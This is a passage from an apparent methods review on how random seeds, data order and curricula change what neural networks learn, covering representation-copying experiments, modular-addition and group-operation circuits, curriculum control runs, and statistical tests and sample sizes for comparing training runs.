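The results so far show that the runs differed in what they could learn next. To test whether the runs' internal representations caused this difference, Yang and Park intervened on the representations. They define a network's representation of a city as its activations after the fifth of its six layers, when it has read the city's code.

In the first experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The networks therefore benefited from the correct geometry, not merely from an extra label for each city.

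In the second experiment they took a high-scoring run as the teacher and a low-scoring run as the recipient. They continued to train the recipient on the ordinary pretraining text, but with the loss

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the fifth-layer activations on text x. This pulls the recipient's activations towards the teacher's. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the same pull still active. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipient to match the teacher's predictions instead of its activations.

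| Treatment | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copy the teacher's predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copy the predictions, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copy the activations, then fine-tune normally | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy the activations before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the predictions brought the recipients' outputs closer to the teacher's but didn't help them with the mixed questions. Even before copying, each recipient chose the same next token as the teacher 81% of the time. So two networks can agree on most outputs and still differ internally in a way that affects what they can learn. The experiment is stronger evidence than a difference in scores because Yang and Park changed the activations and the ability changed with them.

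The table also shows that copying the teacher's activations before fine-tuning was not enough. The large gains appeared only when the teacher kept guiding the recipient while it learned the new task, so they did not come from a good starting representation alone. The teacher's activations clearly mattered, because the recipient scored no higher than 0.17 when it was pulled towards its own earlier activations during fine-tuning instead.

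It is also unclear whether the copied property is the one that produced the original spread. Yang and Park scored the teachers again using fine-tuning restricted by a penalty on changes to the fifth-layer activations. Across 274 teachers, this restricted score correlated at 0.70 with the recipient's performance. But in an experiment with 29 teachers, the recipients' gains correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning also reshaping the representation, which hides its initial quality.

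A repeat of the copying experiment on real language models used the ten public runs of Pythia at each of two sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text gave each invented person's city and each city's country. The models were then tested on which country a person lived in, using people whose country the text had never directly stated. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones.

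The weakest of the smaller models scored 0.22 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.26 when its activations in the tenth of its 12 layers were pulled towards their original values, and 0.40 when they were pulled towards those of a strong run. At 410 million parameters, the experiment covered 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, deep layer and strength of pull. In 22 of them, every treated run scored higher than every control run. Copying from shallower layers added little or nothing. One of the two larger teachers was chosen for its restricted score, though it scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, the bottom of the range. This replication therefore also concerns a difference between runs that their ordinary fine-tuning scores don't show.

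Yang and Park acknowledge that their main results come from a synthetic world and that larger models may behave differently. Their interventions worked only partially, and they couldn't identify which property of a representation makes it good. None of the geometric summaries they tried correlated with later accuracy at more than 0.16 in absolute value. A researcher who measured one of those summaries could therefore miss the difference that mattered for generalization.

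### Modular addition

In smaller tasks, researchers can identify the different computations. Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks represented each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. These networks then used one of two algorithms, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock and the Pizza.

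A network using the Clock adds the two angles. This requires it to multiply coordinates, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. A network using the Pizza instead averages the two points and works out the answer from the position of the midpoint. Its score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

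The correct answer still scores highest, but the first factor shrinks almost to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart automatically. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends heavily on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A ratio near 0 indicates a Pizza network, and a ratio near 1 indicates a Clock network. The ratios for their two example networks were 0.17 and 0.85, although both networks answered every question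 correctly.

Here the algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its architecture. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others. Networks with fixed, uniform attention tended to use the Pizza, and networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, they found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms, and its location also depended on the network's width.

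The experiment provides much less evidence about seeds. Each run had its own randomly chosen attention setting, so we can't tell how often changing the seed alone would switch the algorithm. The paper reports getting a Pizza from a very wide network with ordinary attention "after several tries", which suggests that the seed can matter, but it gives no count. Every training step used the whole training set, so there was no batch order to vary. The experiment therefore can't show that a different shuffle would turn a Clock into a Pizza, although the paper is sometimes taken as evidence that training is unpredictable.

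The Clock and Pizza algorithms don't account for all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed the test for circular representations, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the rest unexplained. A study that counted only Clocks and Pizzas would therefore describe a minority of its runs.

Later researchers have disputed whether these are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that networks with uniform and trainable attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reanalyses one of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. That network's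 neurons look the same as those of a simpler network once their inputs are suitably relabelled.

I think the earlier measurements are consistent with these findings. A Pizza network's scores depend on a − b in a way that a Clock network's scores don't. But a measure of that dependence will vary across networks, while a measure of their shared structure varies very little.

### Group operations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, provide clearer evidence about seeds. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network takes two rearrangements, a and b, as input and has to output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

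Their explanation uses representations in the mathematical sense, which are rules that assign a matrix ρ(a) to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network stores the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the operation that changes nothing. Addition on a circle is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations.

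For rearrangements of five objects, a network can learn one or more of six useful representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same data and architecture but different seeds. Most often, a network learned two, usually the one-dimensional "sign" and the four-dimensional "standard". Others learned more than two, or different ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The order in which the representations appeared during training also varied.

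The seed alone changed which representations the networks learned, though all the networks examined used the same general method. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in contrast to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features and circuits. Transformers also consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks did. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the variation to random seeds in general, and, as with modular addition, the study doesn't isolate the effect of data order.

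This kind of variation can greatly change the result of an ablation, in which a researcher removes part of a network's computation and measures the damage. In one network, removing the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009. In a network that had never learned the standard representation, trying to remove it would have no effect. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two shuffled runs about whether a component is essential.

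### When the data make runs agree or split

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules give the same answer on every training question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule moves "doesn't". On a test of such sentences, a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

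The training data also included plain statements that the network only had to copy. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause that interrupts the main one, as in the unicorn sentence. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. Qin and colleagues varied the mixture of these two types and trained networks from the same 50 seeds on each mixture. Every run was accurate on ordinary questions, but results on the harder test depended strongly on the mixture.

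| Statements to copy | Result over 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | No run learned the hierarchical rule, and scores were close to guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Runs consistently followed the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Many runs were unstable, and the stable ones split between the two rules |
| All centre-embedded | Most runs followed the hierarchical rule |

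The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five distinct structures among centre-embedded statements, training was stable, but networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences like those in the training data. With between five and 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general rule.

The seed therefore determined which rule a network learned only when the data didn't. With the same architecture and the same 50 seeds, the runs agreed closely on one mixture and split on another. The run-to-run spread measured on one dataset can't substitute for the spread on another, even if the datasets look alike. A curriculum that shows some examples more often than others changes the mixture as well as the order, and here a 1% change in the mixture was enough to alter the outcome.

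The result also depended on when the runs were tested. On the original version of the dataset, all runs scored 0% on the harder test shortly after the training loss levelled off, so a researcher who stopped then would have seen no variation between seeds. Some runs began to follow the hierarchical rule only later, and many switched back and forth before training ended.

Architecture and seed also both affected what Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks, described in the previous section, learned. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either that or the counting rule, depending on their settings and seed. Some single-layer networks trained without weight decay judged unfamiliar strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, even though they didn't rely on this shortcut for ordinary strings.

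Networks that followed the same rule could still differ internally. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that tracked where the nesting went wrong. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, but the heads were of two types that behaved differently. Ablation showed that some heads suppressed the rule. A test that perfectly separates the two rules can therefore still miss differences in how networks carry out one of them.

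### Why the results often have two peaks

If one group of runs scores near 0% and another near 100%, the distribution of scores has two peaks. In the earlier sections, two-peaked results came from failed runs, but in the experiments on grammar and parentheses, the runs in both groups had learned the training task.

The way training works probably explains part of this. If two rules both fit the training data, whichever first brings the loss close to zero leaves little gradient for developing the other, so small early differences between runs can lead to different final rules. This would fit Qin and colleagues' finding that stable runs had committed fully to one rule, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

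The tests also exaggerate the separation between runs. Researchers write them so that the two rules disagree on every example, and record only the network's final answer. If a network gives some weight to both rules, a shift from 49% to 51% in the weight on one rule could flip every answer and move the score from 0% to 100%. It is therefore worth checking the probabilities behind the answers before concluding that there are two distinct mechanisms.

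A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. Suppose that 60% of shuffled runs score 100 and the rest score 0. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 49, but no run scores near 60. If a curriculum raised the share of high-scoring runs to 80%, the mean would be 80 and the standard deviation 40. More networks would have learned the high-scoring rule, but describing this as "an improvement of 20 points" would suggest that each network had become somewhat better at the task.

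Small samples make this worse. With the same 60–40 split, three shuffled runs would all land in the same group 28% of the time, and their standard deviation would be zero. If all three scored 100 and a curriculum run scored 0, the difference would look overwhelming, even though a fourth shuffled run would have had a 40% chance of scoring 0. It is more informative to report how many runs fell into each group and to describe the variation within each group separately. Comparing the counts requires the tests for proportions covered in a later section.

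The scores may not form two peaks. Qin and colleagues found two clear peaks only after excluding unstable runs, and they measured instability from changes in the same test accuracy. Excluding those runs is reasonable for studying how stable networks behave, but it removes many of the intermediate scores that an ordinary random-order baseline would contain. In Yang and Park's city experiment, most runs scored at the bottom, with a long thin tail of better ones. Yang and Park divided the runs into four tiers using cut-offs they chose, rather than natural groups. The simplest precaution is to plot every run before deciding how to summarize them.

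### Variation in the measurement itself

A measure of mechanism can give different results for the same network. Yang and Park, for example, fine-tuned the same pretrained networks many times. If fine-tuning is used to measure how good a pretrained representation is, differences between these runs come from the measurement, because the pretrained network is the same each time. The table shows how much the results varied for four of their seven networks, each fine-tuned with 14 seeds.

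| Pretrained network | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Second tier | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Bottom tier | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |

The borderline network could look almost useless or fairly good, depending only on the fine-tuning seed. Results for the best and worst networks varied less. Repeating the measurement on one convenient network may therefore give the wrong idea of how reliable it is on others.

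For the 43 randomly chosen networks, the standard deviation was 0.036 between networks and 0.021 between readings of the same network. Two single readings of one unchanged network would therefore typically differ by about 0.03. A curriculum run and a shuffled run could differ by that much even if their representations were equally good.

Other measurements vary for different reasons. A probe's result depends on the examples used to fit it and sometimes on the probe's own random starting weights. An ablation's result depends on the inputs and on what replaces the removed component. In their parenthesis networks, Li and colleagues found that removing an attention head had only weakly related effects for familiar and unfamiliar strings.

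A learned feature dictionary is a second network, trained to break activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. It has its own random seed, so two dictionaries trained on the same network may contain different features. If a researcher trains one dictionary on a network trained with a curriculum and another on a network trained on shuffled data, a feature that appears in only one dictionary might be absent from the other network, or it might be present there but absent from that network's dictionary. Training two dictionaries on the same network would show how often features are missing only from the dictionary.

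Like a larger test set, repeated measurement is no substitute for training more networks. With n networks and k readings of each, the variance of the overall mean is

(σ²_network + σ²_reading / k) / n.

With the standard deviations above, taking five readings from each of five networks gives a mean with a standard error of 0.017. Taking one reading from each of 25 networks, which is also 25 readings in total, reduces the standard error to 0.008.

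In one experiment, Yang and Park pretrained networks on text that never linked the Americas with the rest of the world, and added the linking statements only during fine-tuning. None of the 25 fine-tuned models generalized to mixed questions, and they calculate from this that the true success rate is below 11%. That calculation treats the 25 models as independent, but they came from only five pretrained networks, with five fine-tuning seeds each. Since 78% of their ordinary pretraining runs also failed to generalize, five ordinary networks would all fail about 28% of the time. Adding the linking statements late may well have caused the failures, but five pretrained networks are too few to establish this.

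## Choosing the runs a curriculum is compared with

A curriculum usually changes more than the order of the data. Early in training, it may also give the network fewer distinct examples, easier ones, or batches that resemble one another more than shuffled batches would. Any of these differences could change the mechanism the network learns, and shuffled runs may differ from curriculum runs in all of them at once. Researchers can separate their effects with control runs that share some of these features with the curriculum.

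| Control | What it shares with the curriculum | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Several ordinary shuffles | The dataset and the training recipe | That one shuffle was unusually good or bad |
| The reversed curriculum | The same examples, sorted by the same score | That any sorted order would have the same effect |
| The same pacing with random examples | The number of examples available at each step | That the gradual growth of the training set is responsible |
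| A shuffle of the examples shown by a given step | Exactly the same examples up to that step | That the choice of examples is responsible |

### Several shuffles instead of one

Vijayakumar and colleagues fine-tuned their code-writing model in five steps, each using a different group of example programs, and repeated this once with the steps in a random order. After each round of training, the model wrote 15 programs. Its score was the share of programs that worked, multiplied by the accuracy of the best one. The researchers treated score differences below 0.05 as noise. The curriculum's best round beat the random order's best round by more than 0.05 at one step, and the reverse was true at two steps.

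They suggest that the curriculum mainly made training more reliable, partly because one round under the random order produced no working programs. But the success rate at that step averaged about 15%, and at that rate 15 independent attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. Five steps can come in 120 orders, and they tried only one random order. They planned two more but ran out of time, and acknowledge that they don't know how much results vary between random orders.

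Pretraining studies also often compare a curriculum with a single random shuffle. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) uses one random-order model per dataset. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, compared their curricula with one random shuffle and used three seeds per ordering only for their two smallest models.

The choice of shuffle can matter more than the formula in the first section suggests. That formula describes plain gradient descent, where swapping two batches changes the result by an amount proportional to η². Most optimizers also use momentum, which carries a fraction β of each update into the next. If the gradients g_A and g_B stay constant and there is no momentum at the start, training on A and then B moves the weights by −η[(1 + β)g_A + g_B]. Training on B and then A moves them by −η[g_A + (1 + β)g_B].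 The two results differ by

ηβ(g_B − g_A),

which is proportional to η and therefore much larger when η is small. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, checked this scaling by replaying batches from one saved state. The variance due to order grew as about η² with momentum and η⁴ without it. Later reshuffling can average out some of the effect, but Sweeney finds that it can be large enough for one seed to reverse a close comparison between two training methods.

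### Sampling orders and sampling seeds

Training on one shuffle with many seeds doesn't replace training on many shuffles. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (Ponnock and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment that varied orders and seeds separately. A program was trained to play the game's first level, which was cut into six segments and presented in the original order, in reverse and in ten random orders. Each random order was run with five seeds, and each of the other two with ten. The main program learns a table of values, not a neural network, and the experiment rearranged a level rather than a dataset, but the same design would work for a curriculum.

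With the original order, the program won 94.7% of its last 500 games on average. The averages for the ten random orders ranged from 64.5% to 95.2%. If Ponnock and Ho had used only one random order as their baseline, they could have found anything from no benefit from the original order, if they drew the best, to a benefit of 30 points, if they drew the worst. Running more seeds with that random order wouldn't have corrected either mistake, because it would only have measured the same order more precisely.

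The paper reports 89.0% ± 8.9 for random orders. The 8.9 must be the standard deviation of the ten averages, because one of the 50 runs won less than 10% of its games, and that run alone would push the standard deviation over all runs above 11. The 8.9 therefore isn't comparable with the 1.6 points reported for the original order, which is the spread across seeds for a single order.

Ponnock and Ho also describe the original order as the only condition in which no run failed. They reach this conclusion by pooling the ten random orders. Only one run failed, so nine of those orders had no failures either. The order with the failed run does seem to have been worse than the rest, since its other four runs averaged only about 80%.

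They repeated the experiment with a neural network and found no detectable effect of order. The network won 76% to 77% of games in all three conditions. They attribute the lack of effect to the network's replay buffer, which stores past moves and samples them at random for training.

The crossed design shows how many orders and seeds a baseline needs. If R random orders are each run from the same S initializations, the variance of the overall mean is

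σ_O²/R + σ_I²/S + σ_IO²/(RS).

Adding seeds shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. If σ_O² = 36, σ_IO² = 16 and σ_I² = 0, the mean of 50 runs of one order has a standard error of 6.0. Ten orders with five seeds each reduce it to 2.0, and 50 runs that each have a new order and a new initialization reduce it to 1.0. Repeating orders helps show whether some are consistently better than others, but drawing a new shuffle for every run is better for estimating the random-order baseline.

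### Reversing the curriculum

A reversed curriculum presents the hardest examples first. It uses the same examples and sorts them just as strictly, so if it has the same effect as the original, going from easy to hard probably isn't the cause.

*Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* includes a test of this kind on a small language model, with one run per order. The scores are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

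| Order of the data | Score on the first platform |
|---|---|
| As stored | 1.719 |
| As stored, but passed through the curriculum's buffer | 1.680 |
| Easy to hard | 1.632 |
| Hard to easy | 1.627 |
| Random shuffle | 1.614 |

Both sorted orders beat the stored order by about the same amount, and a random shuffle did better still. Comparing only the first and third rows would have made the curriculum appear to produce a gain of 0.087. Passing the data through the buffer without reordering them also improved the score, so some of the gain came from the software that implements the curriculum. On a second platform, with a model of the same depth, none of the orders differed from the stored one by more than the noise between seeds. The paper attributes this to an interaction between the first platform's compiler and the order of the data.

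Elgaar and Amiri found that the direction of sorting did matter. They sorted a fixed set of text samples by linguistic scores, including one for verb variety. In a small model, reversing the verb-variety order lost much of the original order's accuracy gain. But sorting also changed the mixture of sources at each stage, and reversing the order reversed those changes too, so the control can't show whether difficulty or source was responsible.

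The gap between a curriculum and its reverse also doesn't measure the curriculum's benefit, because the reversed order may do harm. In the Mario experiment, the original order beat the reversed one by 46 points but beat the average random order by less than 6.

### The same pacing with random examples

Many curricula start with a small set of easy examples and gradually add harder ones. The network therefore sees the first examples repeatedly before it sees the others, which could affect training even if those examples weren't easy. Wu and colleagues tested this with a random curriculum, which grows the training set at the same rate but adds examples in random order.

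They rated each image's difficulty by its c-score, which estimates how often networks trained without that image classify it correctly. They had first checked that several ways of scoring difficulty produced similar rankings. With a linear pacing function, for example, the number of images available at step t is

g(t) = N × min(1, b + (1 − b)t/(aT)),

where N is the number of training images and T is the number of steps. The fraction b is available at the start, and the whole set becomes available after a fraction a of training. If a is greater than 1, the network never sees the whole set.

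Wu and colleagues combined six shapes of pacing function with six values of a and five values of b, which gave 180 combinations. They tried each with the easiest images first, the hardest first and a random order, for a total of 540 strategies. They trained a ResNet-50 three times with each strategy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For comparison, they did 540 ordinary training runs. Each run lasted 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the full training set. The loader kept the classes balanced, so the difficulty ranking applied within each class and an early imbalance between classes couldn't explain the results.

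The best of 180 pacing functions would look good even if none had any effect. If noise is normally distributed, the highest of 180 three-run averages would typically exceed the true mean by about 1.6 times the standard deviation of a single run. Wu and colleagues therefore split their 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group average as a baseline. They also reported the mean of all 540 runs and the mean of the best three runs.

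In standard training, many strategies beat the mean of the ordinary runs, but none significantly beat the baseline that allowed for the search. Ordering the images from easy to hard or from hard to easy made no difference. A random curriculum produced the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. The researchers concluded that any small benefit came from the growing training set, not the ranking of the images. They also found no significant benefit on FOOD101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food.

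The paper's appendix lists only three training seeds, and it is unclear whether all 540 ordinary runs used them. If they did, many of those runs would have differed only through hardware rounding. This may not have mattered much, since Summers and Dinneen found that tiny disturbances can produce nearly the full run-to-run spread.

The results changed only when training was much shorter. Halving the number of steps to 17,600 made no difference, but at 1,760 steps (about five passes) and 352 steps (about one), the easy-first curriculum beat ordinary training and the hard-first one did not. Its advantage grew as training got shorter. At 352 steps the random curriculum also beat ordinary training consistently, so part of the benefit came from pacing alone. Without the random curriculum, Wu and colleagues would have credited the whole benefit to the order of difficulty.

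Easy-first curricula also did much better at every noise level when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels. But the best pacing functions at 20% and 60% noise kept the mislabelled images out of training, so the benefit there may have come from filtering the data. A random order of the correctly labelled images might have worked just as well. Curricula also did best on FOOD101N, a food dataset with naturally noisy labels, though that experiment used only one seed.

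These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't rule out an effect on mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found that showing hard images first made networks learn those images earlier, though final accuracy hardly changed. Their random curriculum also doesn't control for which images are seen most often. Images that enter training early are seen more often over the whole run, and in the easy-first curriculum these are the easy ones. An advantage over the random curriculum could therefore come from seeing easy images more often rather than earlier.

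*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) proposes a framework for separating the effect of order from the effect of total exposure to each level of difficulty. No single curriculum was best across its synthetic tasks, measures of difficulty and training budgets. Elgaar and Amiri avoid unequal exposure by showing each text sample only once in every ordering.

### Shuffling the examples already shown

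Even when a curriculum run and a shuffled run use the same training set, they will have trained on different examples partway through. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference explained the gains from its pretraining curricula, using language models with half a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. With some curricula, accuracy peaked before the model had trained on the hardest text, so the gains might have come from leaving that text out.

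For three of these curricula, they took the text that the model had seen by its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary random-order baseline but did worse than the curriculum runs. The total gain can be divided as

curriculum − random = (curriculum − shuffled subset) + (shuffled subset − random).

The first difference on the right estimates the effect of order, and the second estimates the effect of selection. Both were positive, so on this evidence the choice of text explained only part of the gain. The learning rate was constant, so the gain didn't come from the timing of easy text relative to a falling learning rate.

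But the estimate of the order effect is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the stopping point where the curriculum run scored best, and a peak score usually includes some luck that a new run won't share. It would be fairer to choose the stopping point in advance. They did repeat six curricula and the baseline twice more, drawing new data each time, and the gains held up on average. But only one of the three curricula in the shuffling experiment was among those six, and the paper describes only one shuffled run for each of the three.

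Some curricula also need this control at the end of training, because their overall mixture of examples differs from the baseline's. Zhang and colleagues divided their text into ten equal groups by difficulty. With quadratic pacing, about a quarter of the training text came from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, whereas the random baseline drew on all the groups about equally. An advantage over that baseline could come entirely from using more hard text. To isolate the effect of order, the control would need to use the same 10 billion tokens as the curriculum, in shuffled order.

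### What to vary among the curriculum runs

The curriculum also needs several runs, and these should vary everything that its rule leaves to chance. That always includes the initialization and often the order among equally difficult examples. One curriculum in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* has five stages based on the source of the text, with children's books before Wikipedia, and shuffles the examples within each stage on every pass. Each run should use new shuffles. If all the runs use the same shuffles, the results apply only to that order, and a lucky order could look like an effect of the rule.

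If a curriculum sorts the data strictly, almost nothing but the initialization varies randomly between runs. The curriculum runs may then be more alike than the shuffled runs because they all use the same order. A researcher who wants to claim that such a curriculum makes training more consistent should also repeat a few individual shuffles from several initializations, and compare the spread of the curriculum runs with the spread within each shuffle.

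If the difficulty scores come from a trained network, that network's seed is another source of variation. In the influence-driven study, the random-order model supplies the scores and is also the baseline, so an unusual run would affect both sides of the comparison. Using separate runs for scoring and for the baseline avoids this, and training a new scoring network for each curriculum run shows how much the scores affect the results.

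### When pairing by initialization helps

A researcher can also train one curriculum run and one shuffled run from each initialization and compare them in pairs. Let X_i and Y_i be the values of M for the curriculum and shuffled runs from initialization i. If both have variance σ² and their correlation across initializations is ρ, then

Var(X_i − Y_i) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The mean difference over n independent pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If the two conditions used separate initializations, the variance would be 2σ²/n, so pairing reduces the variance only if ρ is positive. The table gives two examples with σ = 10 and ten pairs.

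| Correlation ρ | Variance of one difference | Standard error of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2.0 |

With ρ = 0.8, ten pairs give as precise an estimate as 50 unpaired runs in each condition. Pairing doesn't change the precision when ρ = 0, and reduces it when ρ is negative.

The crossed design gives an idea of what ρ to expect. Two shuffled runs from the same initialization share the initialization effect but not the order effect or the interaction, so their correlation is

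ρ = σ_I² / (σ_I² + σ_O² + σ_IO²).

The ρ calculated from Dodge and colleagues' BERT grid is roughly 0.1 on MRPC and RTE and 0.2 on CoLA, so pairing would have reduced the variance by only about 10% to 20%. In Yang and Park's ten-by-ten pretraining grid, the correlation was close to zero, so pairing would have hardly reduced the variance at all. A curriculum run and a shuffled run could be more or less strongly correlated than two shuffled runs, but we have little reason to expect a high ρ when the interaction is large.

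Pairing may have helped more in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether language models benefit from first training on artificial strings of brackets. Without that phase, the three seeds had benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Adding it raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.9 between scores with and without the phase, but three pairs are far too few to establish this. Runs with the same seed may also have shared the order of their ordinary training data, which a curriculum run and a shuffled run can't do. The gain was much less consistent on the grammar test BLiMP, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9.

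Two runs with the same seed can still start from different weights, because the curriculum program may draw random numbers before it initializes the network. It is safer to save the initial weights and load them in both runs. Researchers can estimate ρ before training any curriculum runs by training two shuffled runs from each of several initializations. These shuffled runs can also form part of the random-order baseline.

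## How many runs are needed and which test to use

A curriculum can change what training produces by shifting the average of the measure M, by changing how often runs reach a solution that shuffled runs also reach, or by leading to a solution that none of the shuffled runs reach. Each effect calls for a different test, and each test needs a minimum number of runs before it can detect anything.

Each test below produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size.

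### A shifted average

Suppose four curriculum runs score 58, 55, 51 and 46 on a test of mechanism, and four shuffled runs score 48, 44, 42 and 39. The averages are 52.5 and 43.25. A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Under the null hypothesis that data order has no effect, any four of the eight scores were equally likely to come from the curriculum runs. There are 70 ways to choose four scores from eight. The curriculum scores add up to 210, and only one other choice gives a total at least as high (replacing 46 with 48 gives 212). The one-sided p-value, which counts only differences in the curriculum's favour, is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles the p-value to 0.057.

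A permutation test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it can't give a very small p-value with few runs. With n runs in each of the two conditions, there are (2n)!/(n!)² ways to assign the condition labels, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 divided by that number.

| Runs per arm | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
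| 5 | 1/252 = 0.004 |

In a one-sided permutation test, two runs per arm cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however far apart the two groups are. Three runs per arm can just reach 0.05, but only if every curriculum run beats every shuffled run.

A t-test can give much smaller p-values than a permutation test on the same runs because it assumes that the scores are roughly normal. These p-values can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a program ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, although the difference was due only to chance. A two-sided permutation test on the ten final scores could not have given a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The t-test used scores from the whole course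 of training, and scores from successive moments of one run are not independent, which may partly explain the low p-value.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the run-to-run spread. If M has standard deviation σ in both arms, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true effect Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

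n ≈ 2(2.80σ/Δ)².

Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 63. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning and warns that the error rates can be wrong when the data don't meet the test's assumptions.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the formula with 90% power and their standard deviation of 4.4 points. Detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Both were beyond their budget.

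An effect can be real even if it is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same configuration. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of training recipe, less than the 7.7 points that separated runs of a single configuration. But they compared 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

### The standard deviation is uncertain too

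The sample-size formula needs σ, which researchers usually have to estimate from a few runs. If M is normally distributed and n runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for σ runs from

s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅),

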